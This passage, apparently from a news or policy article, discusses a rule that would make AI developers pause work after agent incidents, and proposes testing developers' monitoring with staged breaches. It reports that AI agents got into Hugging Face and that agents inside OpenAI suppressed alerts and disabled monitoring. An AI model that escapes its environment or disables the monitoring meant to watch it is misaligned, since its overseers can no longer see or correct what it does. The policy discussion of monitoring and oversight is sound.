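This rule would have applied around 26 May, more than six weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face. A developer with dozens of such incidents would have to stop work often, and some of the stops would turn out to be unnecessary. The rule also depends on reliable monitoring. The Associated Press reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

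An outside evaluator could test the monitoring by staging harmless breaches without warning the staff on duty. If staff noticed only 12 of 20, regulators could roughly estimate how many breaches the developer misses and would have a better basis for setting the fine. OpenAI says it recently ran a stress test of its monitors with METR, and the two have preliminarily agreed on a broader one.
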